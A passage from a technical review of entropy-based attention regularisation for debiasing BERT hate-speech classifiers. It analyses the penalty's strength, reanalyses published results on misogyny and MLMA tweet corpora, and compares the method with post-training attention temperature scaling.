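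The table also shows that the original grid did not really cover the high end of the trade-off. Even at α = 1, evening out attention completely reduces the total loss by less than the classification loss of a classifier that guesses. Only the wider grid includes values at which the penalty clearly outweighs the classification loss from the start.

The penalty's small range is easy to miss because the penalty itself looks large. For a 20-token post at α = 0.01, it lies between −0.354 and −0.359, about half the size of the cross-entropy loss for guessing, but nearly all of that value is a constant that has no effect on training. Differences in average text length between batches can change the logged value far more than any change in attention.

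### Text length and implementation

A value of α that works in one program or dataset can be far too weak or too strong in another. The next table compares the original formula with two variants. Bonaldi and colleagues average the penalty over layers, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues write it without the second softmax. All figures are for a twelve-layer model.

| Implementation | Range at α = 0.01, 20 tokens | Range at α = 0.01, 120 tokens | α with the original's range, 20 tokens | α with the original's range, 120 tokens |
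|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average over layers | 0.0004 | 0.00008 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| No second softmax | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.00014 | 0.000017 |

A fixed factor of twelve corrects for averaging over layers, but no fixed factor corrects for a missing second softmax, because the penalty's range shrinks with text length when the second softmax is present and grows when it is absent. With it, a 10-token text has nearly eight times the range of a 100-token text. Without it, the range is α × 12 × log *T*, so the 100-token text has twice the range of the 10-token text. Matching ranges is also only a rough guide, since the second softmax changes the gradient's shape as well as its size.

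The effect of α also depends on the number of layers. The original formula sums over the layers, so the same α allows twice the change in a 24-layer model as in a 12-layer one.

These differences make it hard to compare studies that use EAR. The same α gives a weaker penalty on long discussion comments than on tweets, even with identical code. Tuning α separately for each dataset partly compensates for this, but a mixed dataset still puts more pressure on its short texts. One remedy would be to divide each row's shortfall from maximum entropy by the largest possible shortfall for its length, then average over tokens and layers:

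$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \alpha'\,\frac{1}{12\,T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\log T - H_i^{\ell}}{\Delta(T)}.$$

The new strength α′ would be the most the penalty could add to the loss of a text of any length. The original setting of 0.01 corresponds to an α′ of about 0.005 for a 20-token text and 0.001 for a 120-token text. A version without the second softmax would divide by log *T* instead of Δ(*T*).

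### Why a small penalty could still matter

Even with a range of 0.005, the penalty could still affect training, because training follows the gradient of the loss and a small gradient can add up if it keeps pointing in the same direction. Gradients of the classification loss partly cancel out, because one text pushes the score for "women" up and another pushes it down. The entropy gradient pushes towards more even attention in every text. With 4,000 tweets, batches of 64 and 20 epochs, this small push repeats more than 1,000 times.

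The classification loss shrinks as the model learns its training data. Once the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.995, the cross-entropy is 0.005, as large as the penalty's whole range for a 20-token text. From then on, the penalty can have much more influence on the weights. This may be one reason α and the number of epochs need tuning together, since longer training gives a weak penalty more time to act after the model has fitted the labels.

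The optimiser can strengthen this effect. Developers usually fine-tune BERT with a version of Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If the classification gradient for a parameter has nearly vanished, even a weak entropy gradient can produce a step of ordinary size. The penalty could then affect which weights training settles on, among sets that classify the training texts equally well but spread attention differently.

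It is also possible that α = 0.01 hardly changes attention. Attanasio and colleagues do not report how much higher attention entropy was in their EAR classifiers than in plain BERT. If the entropies were almost equal, the differences in accuracy and bias would need another explanation, such as the two models' different stopping rules.

### An experiment to test the strength

An ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time, could distinguish these possibilities. It would train BERT for 20 epochs without early stopping at α = 0 and at each power of ten from 0.0001 to 100, using the same ten seeds for each value. It would measure each classifier's attention entropy on unseen texts, F1 score on the ordinary test set and bias on template sentences. It should report entropy separately for short and long texts because, according to the formula, the effect should be weaker on long ones.

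The most important comparison is between α = 0 and α = 0.01, the published strength. If both give the same entropy and the same bias, the penalty does nothing at that strength, and any gain over early-stopped BERT comes from the longer training. If entropy rises and bias falls steadily as α grows, the penalty probably works as intended. If bias falls but entropy stays the same, the broader-attention explanation is wrong or incomplete.

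A few runs with a negative α, which rewards concentrated attention, would be a useful control. If they reduced bias as much as the positive values did, disturbing attention in either direction might be enough to reduce bias. Repeating the experiment without the second softmax, at matched ranges, would show whether the size of the penalty or its exact form matters more.

Much of the material needed to compare the eight settings from α = 0 to α = 100 is already available. According to the README, the MLMA tweets are online, the two misogyny datasets are available on request, and the code includes scripts that train ten seeds and evaluate them on the templates. At the reported 22 hours for ten seeds, all eight settings would take about 176 GPU hours per dataset.

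## The original results on three hate-speech corpora

Attanasio and colleagues tested EAR at a single strength, α = 0.01, on three collections of tweets. For each, they fine-tuned BERT with and without the penalty, then measured F1 on held-out tweets and bias on template sentences. EAR had a higher average subgroup AUC than plain BERT on all three. The gain varies a lot between collections, and some of it may come from longer training rather than the penalty.

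### The corpora and their templates

| Corpus | Training tweets | Test tweets | Hateful share (training, test) | Template sentences | Identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | 4,000 | 1,000 | 45%, 46% | 1,464 | 12 |
| Italian misogyny | 5,000 | 1,000 | 47%, 50% | 1,908 | 18 |
| MLMA (English part) | 5,082 | 565 | 88%, 88% | 77,000 | 50 |

The English misogyny tweets come from a 2018 competition. According to *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)*, the organisers searched Twitter for slurs, monitored the accounts of likely victims, and downloaded the posts of users who declared their hatred of women in their profiles. The training and test tweets contain different mixes of misogyny. General insults fall from 57% of the misogynous tweets in the training set to 31% in the test set, while claims of male superiority rise from 8% to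 27%, so a classifier that mainly learns insults will miss much of the misogyny in the test set. The best entry had an accuracy of 70.4% in English, compared with 84.4% in Italian.

*AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020) describes the Italian corpus, which comes from a later edition of the competition. Its training and test tweets date from different periods. The templates include "X dovrebbero essere protette" (X should be protected), which is harmless, and "X dovrebbero essere uccise" (X should be killed), which is hateful. Attanasio and colleagues report that 53% of the test tweets are hateful, but Fersini and colleagues count 500 misogynous and 500 harmless ones. The 53% is probably a mistake, since it matches the share of training tweets that are harmless (2,663 of 5,000).

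In MLMA, a tweet can have several labels. Attanasio and colleagues counted a tweet as harmless only if its sole label was "normal", which left very few harmless examples. To compensate, they divided each tweet's loss by its class's share of the training data, so a harmless tweet counted about seven times as much as a hateful one. They tested the MLMA classifiers on Dixon and colleagues' 50 identity terms, placed in templates written for toxic comments rather than tweets.

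### Baselines and significance tests

Attanasio and colleagues trained each model with ten random seeds and averaged the results. They compared EAR with plain BERT, SOC (which penalises the importance of listed words), Zhang and colleagues' instance weighting and, for each corpus, a system that other researchers had built for it. They kept the published settings for SOC and the systems built for each corpus. The comparison probably favours EAR, because they chose its strength and number of epochs by searching on these corpora, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had developed SOC on different data.

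To test for significance, they compared the classifiers' F1 scores on 1,000 random samples, each containing 20% of the test set. They did not test the AUC measures, because they thought this would require an assumption about how labels are distributed across identity terms. The paper therefore has no significance tests for the bias improvements, which are its main point.

The test is also too optimistic for F1 scores on templates. The 1,464 English sentences are roughly 122 contexts, each repeated with 12 identity terms. If a classifier misjudges one context, it may misjudge all 12 versions, but the test treats these errors as independent evidence. Sampling whole contexts with all their identity terms would have avoided this problem (author's own observation).

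### Results for BERT, SOC and EAR

The scores in the table are percentages. Hateful F1 is the score for the hateful class alone, and weighted F1 is the average of both classes' scores, weighted by each class's share of the texts. SOC uses Kennedy and colleagues' list for the English corpora and a translation of it for the Italian corpus.

| Corpus | Method | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | Template F1 (weighted / hateful) | Test-tweet F1 (weighted / hateful) |
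|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | BERT | 70.97 | 66.62 | 58.19 / 64.61 | 69.60 / 70.21 |
| English misogyny | BERT+SOC | 78.11 | 76.60 | 51.88 / 58.89 | 57.39 / 60.47 |
| English misogyny | BERT+EAR | 80.08 | 75.18 | 62.59 / 70.58 | 70.90 / 70.83 |
| Italian misogyny | BERT | 47.30 | 47.54 | 39.72 / 61.17 | 81.57 / 83.56 |
| Italian misogyny | BERT+SOC | 45.54 | 45.88 | 46.34 / 51.62 | 80.28 / 81.73 |
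| Italian misogyny | BERT+EAR | 48.59 | 48.65 | 40.64 / 62.71 | 83.29 / 84.68 |
| MLMA | BERT | 69.38 | 67.12 | 50.24 / 39.65 | 64.70 / 70.14 |
| MLMA | BERT+SOC | 56.15 | 55.58 | 33.79 / 59.89 | 76.49 / 86.24 |
| MLMA | BERT+EAR | 74.31 | 71.25 | 40.09 / 67.45 | 83.05 / 91.88 |

The best evidence for EAR comes from the English misogyny corpus, where it raised subgroup AUC by 9.1 points over plain BERT and BPSN AUC by 8.6 points. Subgroup AUC was higher for all 12 words charted, including "girlfriend" and "lady". F1 on real tweets was also slightly higher, though not significantly, which suggests that reducing bias did not reduce accuracy.

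SOC still leads on one of the bias measures for this corpus, with a BPSN AUC of 76.60 against 75.18 for EAR. BNSP AUC is identical here, for the reason given in the background section. But SOC's weighted F1 on real tweets is more than 13 points below EAR's. Attanasio and colleagues also report that SOC's results varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 37% over ten runs compared with 13% for EAR.

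They do not state which measure these two percentages describe. SOC's 37% is unlikely to be in AUC points. For scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 78, the largest possible standard deviation is about 41, so nearly every run would have to score close to 0 or 100 to reach 37. If EAR's 13% means 13% of its average subgroup AUC, the standard deviation is 10.4 points and the standard error over ten seeds is 3.3. EAR's two-point lead over SOC could then easily be due to chance. The spread for plain BERT is unpublished, but if it matched EAR's, EAR's nine-point lead over BERT would be about two standard errors of the difference (author's own calculations).

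A small network that Nozza and colleagues built in 2019 without BERT had a higher F1 than EAR on the English test tweets (72.29 weighted, 71.62 for the hateful class). But its subgroup AUC on the templates was 49.83, no better than guessing, and adding harmless tweets that contained the identity terms raised it only to 50.27. A classifier can therefore do as well as BERT on ordinary test tweets and still fail on the templates.

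### When the word list is incomplete or translated

Attanasio and colleagues ran two further experiments to support their case against lists. In the first, they removed "woman" and "women" from SOC's list to imitate a developer who overlooks a group. SOC's subgroup AUC on English misogyny fell from 78.11 to 68.58, below plain BERT's. A list-based penalty therefore gives little protection to a group the list leaves out.

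In the same experiment, SOC's hateful F1 on the test tweets fell to 43.65, compared with 70.21 for plain BERT. The words missing from SOC's list can't explain this gap, because plain BERT has no list at all. Most of the remaining words on the list concern religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, which should be uncommon in tweets about women, so SOC should have behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning. Unsuitable settings or a few failed training runs seem more likely causes, and either could also have lowered the scores of SOC with its full list.

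The full-list result suggests that a list can help with words it does not contain. Only two of the 12 identity terms in the English templates, "woman" and "women", are on Kennedy and colleagues' list. If SOC had helped only these two, each would have needed to gain about 43 points to raise the average by 7.1, but a score near BERT's average of 71 can rise by only 29. Some of the gain must have come from other words, such as "girl" or "wife" (author's own calculation). An incomplete list might therefore be enough if the missing words are close in meaning to listed ones, but not if a whole group is missing.

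For the second experiment, Attanasio and colleagues translated the list into Italian with Google Translate, keeping both masculine and feminine forms. SOC's subgroup AUC was 45.54, below plain BERT's 47.30 and EAR's 48.59. They conclude that simply translating the list is not an option. All three scores are close to chance, so they are weak evidence for that conclusion. Without a list written by Italian speakers for comparison, it is also impossible to tell whether the translation or SOC caused the low score.

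Lists require developers to know in advance which groups the data mention, and this practical argument against them does not depend on these experiments. Adding harmless examples has the same weakness and also requires training on many more texts. Attanasio and colleagues point out that this method gains an unfair advantage on templates when the added examples contain the same identity terms as the test. EAR cannot benefit from this overlap.

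After the 2020 competition, Fersini and colleagues, including Nozza, who later worked on EAR, concluded that fair models require a domain-specific mitigation strategy. The winning entry had used Wikipedia sentences containing some of the test's identity terms.

### What the F1 scores imply about errors

The motivation for EAR is false positives, such as the harmless "Girl, I adore you". AUC does not show how many harmless texts a classifier flags, because it ignores the threshold, but the two F1 scores together do. Let *t* be the share of hateful texts that a classifier flags and *f* the share of harmless ones. In a template set with equal numbers of both, the F1 scores for the two classes are

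$$F_{\text{hateful}} = \frac{2t}{1+t+f}, \qquad F_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{2(1-f)}{3-t-f}.$$

The weighted F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, so the published scores are enough to solve for *t* and *f*. For English misogyny, EAR's weighted F1 of 62.59 and misogynous-class F1 of 70.58 imply an F1 of 54.60 for the harmless class, which gives *t* = 0.86 and *f* = 0.57. The same method works for the test tweets if the class sizes are known. All the rates below are the author's own calculations, and they are approximate because the calculation treats published averages over ten seeds as the scores of one classifier.

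| Test set | BERT: hateful flagged | BERT: harmless flagged | EAR: hateful flagged | EAR: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny, tweets | 78% | 37% | 77% | 34% |
| English misogyny, templates | 75% | 56% | 86% | 57% |
| Italian misogyny, tweets | 93% | 29% | 92% | 25% |
| Italian misogyny, templates | 83% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| MLMA, tweets | 57% | 43% | 95% | 88% |
| MLMA, templates | 31% | 26% | 98% | 93% |

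EAR brought a modest improvement on real misogyny tweets. It reduced the false positive rate by three or four percentage points but missed about one point more of the hateful tweets. In the English test set, that is about 17 fewer false positives and 4 more misses among 1,000 tweets.

On the English templates, by contrast, EAR caught more of the hateful sentences than plain BERT at the usual threshold of 0.5. But it still flagged more than half of the harmless sentences about women, about as many as BERT did. EAR's higher AUC means that it ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones more reliably, so a different threshold could reduce the false positives.

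Attanasio and colleagues describe the errors inconsistently. They define false positives as "hateful instances wrongly recognized as non-hateful", which is the definition of false negatives. They then report that EAR lowered the false negative rate by an average of 15.04% compared with BERT and SOC, without naming the test set or stating whether this is a relative change. But they also say that about 95% of the difference in performance comes from non-hateful texts, which by definition cannot produce false negatives. The passage makes more sense if the two terms are swapped throughout, so that the 15.04% refers to non-hateful texts wrongly flagged as hateful. Attanasio repeats the wording in the thesis, so it remains unclear which reading is correct.

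The paper also includes seven tweets that EAR classified correctly and SOC did not. Plain BERT got five of them wrong as well. All seven are harmless, and they illustrate three common situations:

- someone uses a slur jokingly or quotes song lyrics;
- a harmless text contains several words associated with misogyny, as when a woman writes about having been a victim of rape and abuse;
- someone insults a man with a word that usually targets women.

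The example about abuse shows why the problem matters, since a site that removed such a tweet would be silencing a victim. But Attanasio and colleagues chose only cases in which EAR was right. The insults aimed at men are also weak evidence that EAR uses more context. One of these tweets consists of a user name and a three-word insult. Unless the user name reveals that the target is a man, there is no further context to use, and EAR may have been right simply because it flags insults less often overall.

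### Italian scores near chance

On the Italian templates, no method that Attanasio and colleagues measured with AUC did better than guessing. The subgroup AUCs range from 45.54 for SOC to 48.59 for EAR, and instance weighting scored 48.10. EAR scored 1.3 points higher than plain BERT, but both rank a harmless sentence above a hateful one slightly more than half the time. Calling one of these classifiers less biased than another makes little sense, because none of them can tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

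The template sentences are not unusually difficult. Attanasio's system for the 2020 competition trained on labelled templates as well as tweets, both supplied by the organisers, and scored an F1 of 85.92 on the templates, averaged over the two classes. Training on the tweets alone apparently does not prepare a classifier for such sentences.

One possible reason is that the Italian training tweets contain many compliments in misogynous contexts. These tweets come from the 2018 edition of the competition, in which stereotypes and objectification were the most common form of misogyny in Italian. Three forms of "beautiful" are also among the ten Italian words with the lowest attention entropy. A classifier that associates "bella" with misogyny will give a high score to harmless templates that praise women's looks. Fersini and colleagues list "nonne belle" (beautiful grandmothers) among the sentences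 that the competing systems often got wrong. They also found that about 48% of sentences with two rare verbs, meaning to beat up and to torture, received the wrong label. If compliments score high and unfamiliar threats score low, the AUC can fall below 50 (author's own explanation).

EAR raised the weighted F1 on the Italian test tweets from 81.57 to 83.29. This difference is significant at the 1% level and is better evidence of a benefit in Italian than any of the template scores.

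### MLMA and the classifier that flags everything

EAR's largest improvement on real tweets is on MLMA, where the hateful F1 on the test set rose from 70.14 with plain BERT to 91.88. But 88% of these tweets are hateful, so a classifier that labels every tweet hateful scores 93.80. Its weighted F1 is 82.84, just below EAR's 83.05. A word-based baseline classifier from Ousidhoum and colleagues has exactly the same two scores. Labelling every tweet hateful produces these scores if the test set has 499 hateful and 66 non-hateful tweets (author's own calculation).

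Given these class sizes, EAR's scores imply that it flagged about 58 of the 66 harmless tweets, compared with 29 for plain BERT. EAR caught far more of the hateful tweets mainly because it flagged nearly every tweet.

The same shift is even clearer on the templates. Flagging every sentence gives a weighted F1 of 33.33 and a hateful F1 of 66.67, and EAR's scores of 40.09 and 67.45 are not much higher. Plain BERT's weighted F1 was ten points higher than EAR's. By the estimates above, EAR flagged 98% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones, while plain BERT flagged 31% and 26%. Each classifier's two rates are only five points apart, so neither would help a moderator much at the 0.5 threshold. Attanasio and colleagues nevertheless offer the MLMA classifier on Hugging Face as "a debiased alternative to a BERT classifier". Anyone who downloads it should choose a new threshold on their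 own data before using it.

EAR raised the subgroup AUC from 69.38 to 74.31 and the BPSN AUC from 67.12 to 71.25. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged, so EAR must have ordered the sentences better, not just flagged more of them. But a good AUC in this table does not guarantee usable decisions, because instance weighting had nearly the same subgroup AUC as EAR, 74.14, and its F1 scores also match those of a classifier that flags everything. EAR did better than instance weighting in the comparison between groups, with a BPSN AUC 5.5 points higher.

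### Longer training as an alternative explanation

The EAR classifiers differed from plain BERT in their training schedule as well as in the penalty. Attanasio and colleagues generally trained for up to 30 epochs, stopping once validation loss had not improved for five epochs. For EAR, they trained for 20 epochs without early stopping. The paper includes no BERT classifier trained for 20 epochs without the penalty, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two changes.

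Training and evaluating ten seeds on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, took an average of 7 hours per corpus for plain BERT, 22 for EAR and 72 for SOC. That is about 2 hours for one EAR classifier and 7 for one SOC classifier. Attanasio and colleagues report that computing the entropy adds no significant time, so EAR's extra 15 hours over plain BERT must come almost entirely from extra epochs.

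If 20 epochs took at most 22 hours, plain BERT can have trained for only about 6.4 epochs in 7 hours. Early stopping cannot end training before the sixth epoch, so the validation loss was usually lowest after the first epoch or soon after (author's own calculation). EAR therefore trained about three times as long as plain BERT in total, and perhaps up to 20 times as long as BERT's best checkpoint. According to the released code's README, the training scripts save both the best and the last checkpoint for every seed, and the template-test example uses the last. The paper does not specify which checkpoint produced the published scores.

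Longer training could account for much of the MLMA result. Early in training, the extra weight on harmless tweets keeps a classifier from flagging everything. This fits the scores of plain BERT, which flagged just over half of the test tweets. After 20 epochs, a network as large as BERT has probably learned the labels of almost all 5,082 training tweets. The loss is then close to zero for both classes, so multiplying it by seven makes little difference, and the classifier can drift back towards flagging most new tweets, as EAR did (author's own explanation). Anyone rerunning the experiment should also check that both models use the class weights, because the code applies them only if the user adds an option to the training command.

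This explanation does not apply to the English misogyny corpus, where the classes are nearly balanced. Longer training might still have improved or worsened the classifier's ranking of template sentences. Attanasio and colleagues may already have run something close to the missing comparison, because their search included α = 0.0001 with 20 epochs, which is practically the same as training without the penalty. A subgroup AUC near 71 at that setting would mean that the penalty produced most of EAR's gain, whereas one near 80 would mean that the extra epochs did.

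## Raising or lowering attention entropy after training

EAR is based on the assumption that a classifier becomes fairer when its attention spreads more evenly. Zayed and colleagues tested this in a 2023 preprint, revised in 2024. They raised and lowered the attention entropy of trained classifiers and compared the classifiers' decisions on sentences about men and women. Some classifiers were fairer with lower entropy. They also trained classifiers with EAR, and most of these were slightly less fair than classifiers trained without it.

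### One factor for every attention score

Their method, entropy-based attention temperature scaling (EAT), multiplies every attention score by a number β before the softmax:

$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta\, q_i^{\top}K}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

With β = 1, the classifier is unchanged. Values below 1 shrink the differences between scores, and at β = 0 every token gets the same weight. Values above 1 enlarge the differences, so the token with the highest score gets a larger share of the weight as β increases.

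Here is one row for the sentence "women can vote too", with invented scores (author's own calculations):

| Token | Score | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | 2 | 0.427 | 0.610 | 0.981 |
| vote | 1 | 0.259 | 0.225 | 0.018 |
| can | 0 | 0.157 | 0.083 | 0.0003 |
| too | 0 | 0.157 | 0.083 | 0.0003 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.295 | 1.049 | 0.096 |

If a row's scores are fixed, its entropy never rises as β grows. Its derivative with respect to β is −β times the variance of the scores under the row's attention weights (author's own derivation). This matches the general result in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that standard temperature scaling raises entropy as the temperature, 1/β, increases.

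In a twelve-layer network, this guarantee strictly covers only the first layer, because that layer's new output changes the queries and keys of the second, and therefore its scores. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* describes a similar complication in language models that produce text one word at a time. Applying a higher temperature to each word separately can lower the entropy of the whole text. In Zayed and colleagues' measurements, attention entropy did rise as β fell.

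EAT requires no training. In FairLangProc, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues provide it as a function, `add_EAT_hook`, which takes a trained model and a value of β. Multiplying the weights and biases that produce the query vectors by β has the same effect, so a developer could also make the change permanent (author's own observation).

EAT also affects rows that EAR can barely change, such as the four-token row with 0.97 of its weight on one token. With β = 0.5, EAT lowers that weight to 0.77 and raises the row's entropy from 0.168 to 0.800 nats (author's own calculation). EAT also changes each head directly, whereas EAR uses only the average of the heads.

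### Six classifiers and two directions

Zayed and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which has nearly the same architecture as BERT but different pre-training. They used three datasets: tweets labelled for sexism (20.3% positive), Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity (9.6%), and toxicity data (6.0%) from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. They trained for 15 epochs on the first two datasets and 4 on Jigsaw, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

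For each classifier they tried every β from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. They chose between these values by the same rule as for α, taking the best demographic parity (1 is the fairest) with a loss of less than 3% in validation AUC. They did the same for classifiers that they had trained with EAR:

| Dataset | Model | Best β, ordinary training | Best β, after EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BERT | 0.5 | 0.4 |
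| Twitter | RoBERTa | 4 | 4 |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 9 | 10 |
| Jigsaw | BERT | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After ordinary training, raising attention entropy worked better in four cases and lowering it worked better in two, both with RoBERTa. RoBERTa stayed within the AUC limit even at a β of 9, an extreme setting that would put 99.99% of the weight in the example row on "women".

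The pattern held when Zayed and colleagues combined EAT with other debiasing methods. Across 36 combinations of dataset, model and training method, the best β raised entropy in 24, lowered it in 11 and left it unchanged in one (author's own count). It raised entropy in all 18 combinations with BERT. The 11 in which it lowered entropy all used RoBERTa on Twitter or Wikipedia. The best direction therefore depended on the model and the dataset, and hardly at all on how the classifier had been debiased.

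These results depend on the AUC limit. As β approached 0, fairness rose and performance fell, so a large enough increase in entropy also tends to improve demographic parity. A β of 4 or 9 was the best value RoBERTa could use without losing too much AUC, and a looser limit might have led to a value near 0 instead. This does not justify the assumption behind EAR, though, because a developer needs a classifier that still works.

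### EAR against the data-based methods

The next table gives the change in demographic parity relative to ordinary training, in percent, with one standard deviation. MABEL is a 2022 method that reduces gender bias using textual entailment data, which consists of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. Zayed and colleagues did not run it on Jigsaw because it required too much computation.

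| Dataset | Model | EAR | Counterfactual augmentation | MABEL | EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BERT | −3.30 ± 2.68 | 1.83 ± 0.93 | 1.05 ± 1.10 | 1.87 ± 0.86 |
| Twitter | RoBERTa | −0.19 ± 1.03 | 1.96 ± 1.37 | 2.71 ± 1.4 | 0.94 ± 0.68 |
| Wikipedia | BERT | −1.46 ± 1.04 | 0.79 ± 1.18 | 2.72 ± 1.3 | 2.72 ± 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 1.12 ± 0.94 | 2.46 ± 1.01 | 2.32 ± 0.77 |
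| Jigsaw | BERT | −0.08 ± 0.49 | 2.22 ± 0.48 | – | 2.28 ± 0.17 |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | −0.41 ± 0.93 | 1.24 ± 0.73 | – | 0.60 ± 0.64 |

EAR lowered demographic parity in five of six cases. Only two of these drops, both with BERT, exceed one standard deviation. They are about three standard errors from zero, which is moderate evidence of a real drop given five seeds and six comparisons. The other four results are compatible with no effect (author's own calculations). The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that EAR makes classifiers fairer by this measure, but weaker reason to think that it usually makes them less fair.

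Relative changes of this size can still matter. Suppose an ordinary classifier has a demographic parity of 0.95, a 5-percentage-point gap between the original sentences and the swapped ones. A 3.30% decrease in parity would widen the gap to 8.1 points, while EAT's 1.87% increase would narrow it to 3.2.

Counterfactual augmentation did better than EAR in all six cases, and the error bars do not overlap in three of them, all with BERT. On average, it raised demographic parity by 1.5%, whereas EAR lowered it by 0.9%. Counterfactual substitution also beat EAR in all six cases, with gains between 1.00% and 1.71%. Instance weighting beat EAR in five of the six, though by only 0.03 points for BERT on Jigsaw.

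EAT's average was higher than EAR's in every case, and their error bars overlap only for RoBERTa on Twitter and Jigsaw. EAT had no clear lead over augmentation, since its average was higher in four cases and lower in two, and the error bars don't overlap only for BERT on Wikipedia, where the gap between them is 0.02 points. Combining MABEL with EAT gave the best Twitter result for each model, 1.95% with BERT and 3.55% with RoBERTa.

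The list-based methods, augmentation and substitution, have an advantage on this test because they swap gender words in the training data, and demographic parity measures the effect of swapping gender words. EAR receives no information about which words matter. But this advantage cannot explain why EAR did worse than no debiasing.

Deleting gender words from the data, which Zayed and colleagues call gender blindness, brought little or no improvement, with changes between −1.97% and 0.22%. If they had also deleted these words from the templates, the original and swapped sentences would have been identical and demographic parity would have been exactly 1. They must therefore have left some gender words in the test sentences, and a classifier trained without such words had not learned to handle them (author's own observation).

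### Conflict with the original results

Attanasio and colleagues had found that EAR raised the subgroup AUC on English misogyny templates by nine points. Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Their EAR classifiers trained for 20 epochs, about three times as long as plain BERT. In Zayed and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary run plus an EAR run took 2.00 to 2.08 times as long as an ordinary run alone, so the two runs must have been about equally long. If the extra epochs caused much of EAR's original gain, that gain would disappear in Zayed and colleagues' comparison (author's own inference).

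AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, while demographic parity depends on which sentences cross the threshold. By the estimates in the previous section, EAR improved the ranking of the English templates but still flagged 57% of the harmless ones, about as many as plain BERT. A classifier could improve on AUC and get worse on demographic parity, so both sets of results may be correct.

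### When wider attention adds stereotypes

According to Zayed and colleagues, whether raising or lowering attention entropy reduces bias depends on what the wider context contains. More even attention helps if the classifier was concentrating on words linked to a stereotype, because it shifts weight to other words. If the classifier was concentrating on neutral words, spreading attention more evenly gives the stereotyped words more weight.

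One of their examples from Wikipedia begins "Emilia, do you find more information about this Swedish diva?" If a head attends mainly to "Emilia", a β below 1 shifts some of its weight to words such as "information". If it attends mainly to "information", the same β shifts weight to "Emilia" and "diva", while a β above 1 would reduce the weight on those two words.

This explanation is plausible, and it points to a real gap in EAR, which encourages even attention regardless of which words gain from it. But BERT and RoBERTa needed opposite changes in entropy on the same tweets and the same Wikipedia comments, so the explanation holds only if the two models concentrate on different kinds of words. A direct test would measure how much attention each classifier gives to gender words at β = 1 and check whether this predicts if raising or lowering entropy works better.

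Separator tokens might also be involved. Clark and colleagues found that many BERT heads place most of their attention on SEP when their function does not apply to the input. If a row of 20 tokens has 0.60 of its weight on SEP and the rest spread evenly, setting β = 0.5 lowers the weight on SEP to 0.22, so the head draws much more on the words of the text. Setting β = 4 raises it above 0.999, which practically switches the head off (author's own calculation). If RoBERTa's heads behave similarly, a high β might reduce bias by switching heads off, regardless of which words they would have used. Repeating the experiment without scaling the special tokens would test this conjecture.

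### Why EAT may have helped BERT where EAR did not

BERT became fairer on all three datasets when Zayed and colleagues raised its attention entropy after training, but not when they trained it with a penalty that raises entropy. There are several possible reasons for this difference, all of them the author's own conjectures.

The penalty may have changed attention very little. After EAR, the best β for BERT was 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 on the three datasets, compared with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 after ordinary training. If EAR had already evened out the attention by a useful amount, EAT should have needed to change it less, and the best β should have moved closer to 1. It did so only on Jigsaw, by 0.1. Zayed and colleagues tried values of α up to 100, but the selected value may have been small. This would explain why EAR brought no gain, but not why demographic parity fell.

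During training, a network can also adapt to a penalty by enlarging the value vectors of words that lose attention. EAT doesn't change the value vectors, so lowering β from 1 to 0.5 in the example row reduces the contribution of "women" by 30%.

Tuning also favours EAT. Its search covers 101 values, compared with nine for EAR, and includes β = 1, which leaves the classifier unchanged. EAT's results compare each network with itself, while EAR's compare two separately trained networks, so ordinary variation between runs adds noise to EAR's results. But augmentation also involves retraining, and it still improved demographic parity in all six cases.

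Finally, some of EAT's gain may come from a change in how many sentences the classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 100 template sentences in the original wording and 45 after the swap. Its demographic parity is 0.95. If a new β lowers all the scores and the classifier now flags 30 and 27, demographic parity rises to 0.97. That is a gain of 2.1%, about the size of EAT's improvements with BERT, although the classifier still flags 10% fewer sentences after the swap. If the scores keep the same order, the AUC does not change, so the 3% limit would not prevent this. A classifier that flags more sentences could lose parity in the same way, and EAR did flag more of the English misogyny templates than plain BERT. Reporting the share of flagged sentences at each β would show whether this happened.

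### Names that keep the most attention

Zayed and colleagues also looked at which token receives the most attention in two harmless Wikipedia comments:

| Comment | Model | Ordinary training | EAR | EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to "Dan" to fix a file that refers to Wikipedia | BERT | Dan | Dan | Wikipedia |
| A request to "Emilia" to help complete an article about a Swedish diva | RoBERTa | Emilia | Emilia | article |

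They conclude that EAT directs attention to more relevant words, while ordinary classifiers and EAR focus more on gendered ones. The examples do show that EAR can leave a name as the most-attended token. This is unsurprising because the penalty never targets a particular word and can make a row of attention weights more even without changing their order.

Two hand-picked comments are very weak evidence for the broader claim. It is also unclear why "Wikipedia" or "article" would be relevant to whether a comment is toxic. EAT preserves the order of the weights within a row if the scores stay the same, so it cannot directly move "Wikipedia" ahead of "Dan". The change in order must come from later layers, where the scores are different, or from averaging.

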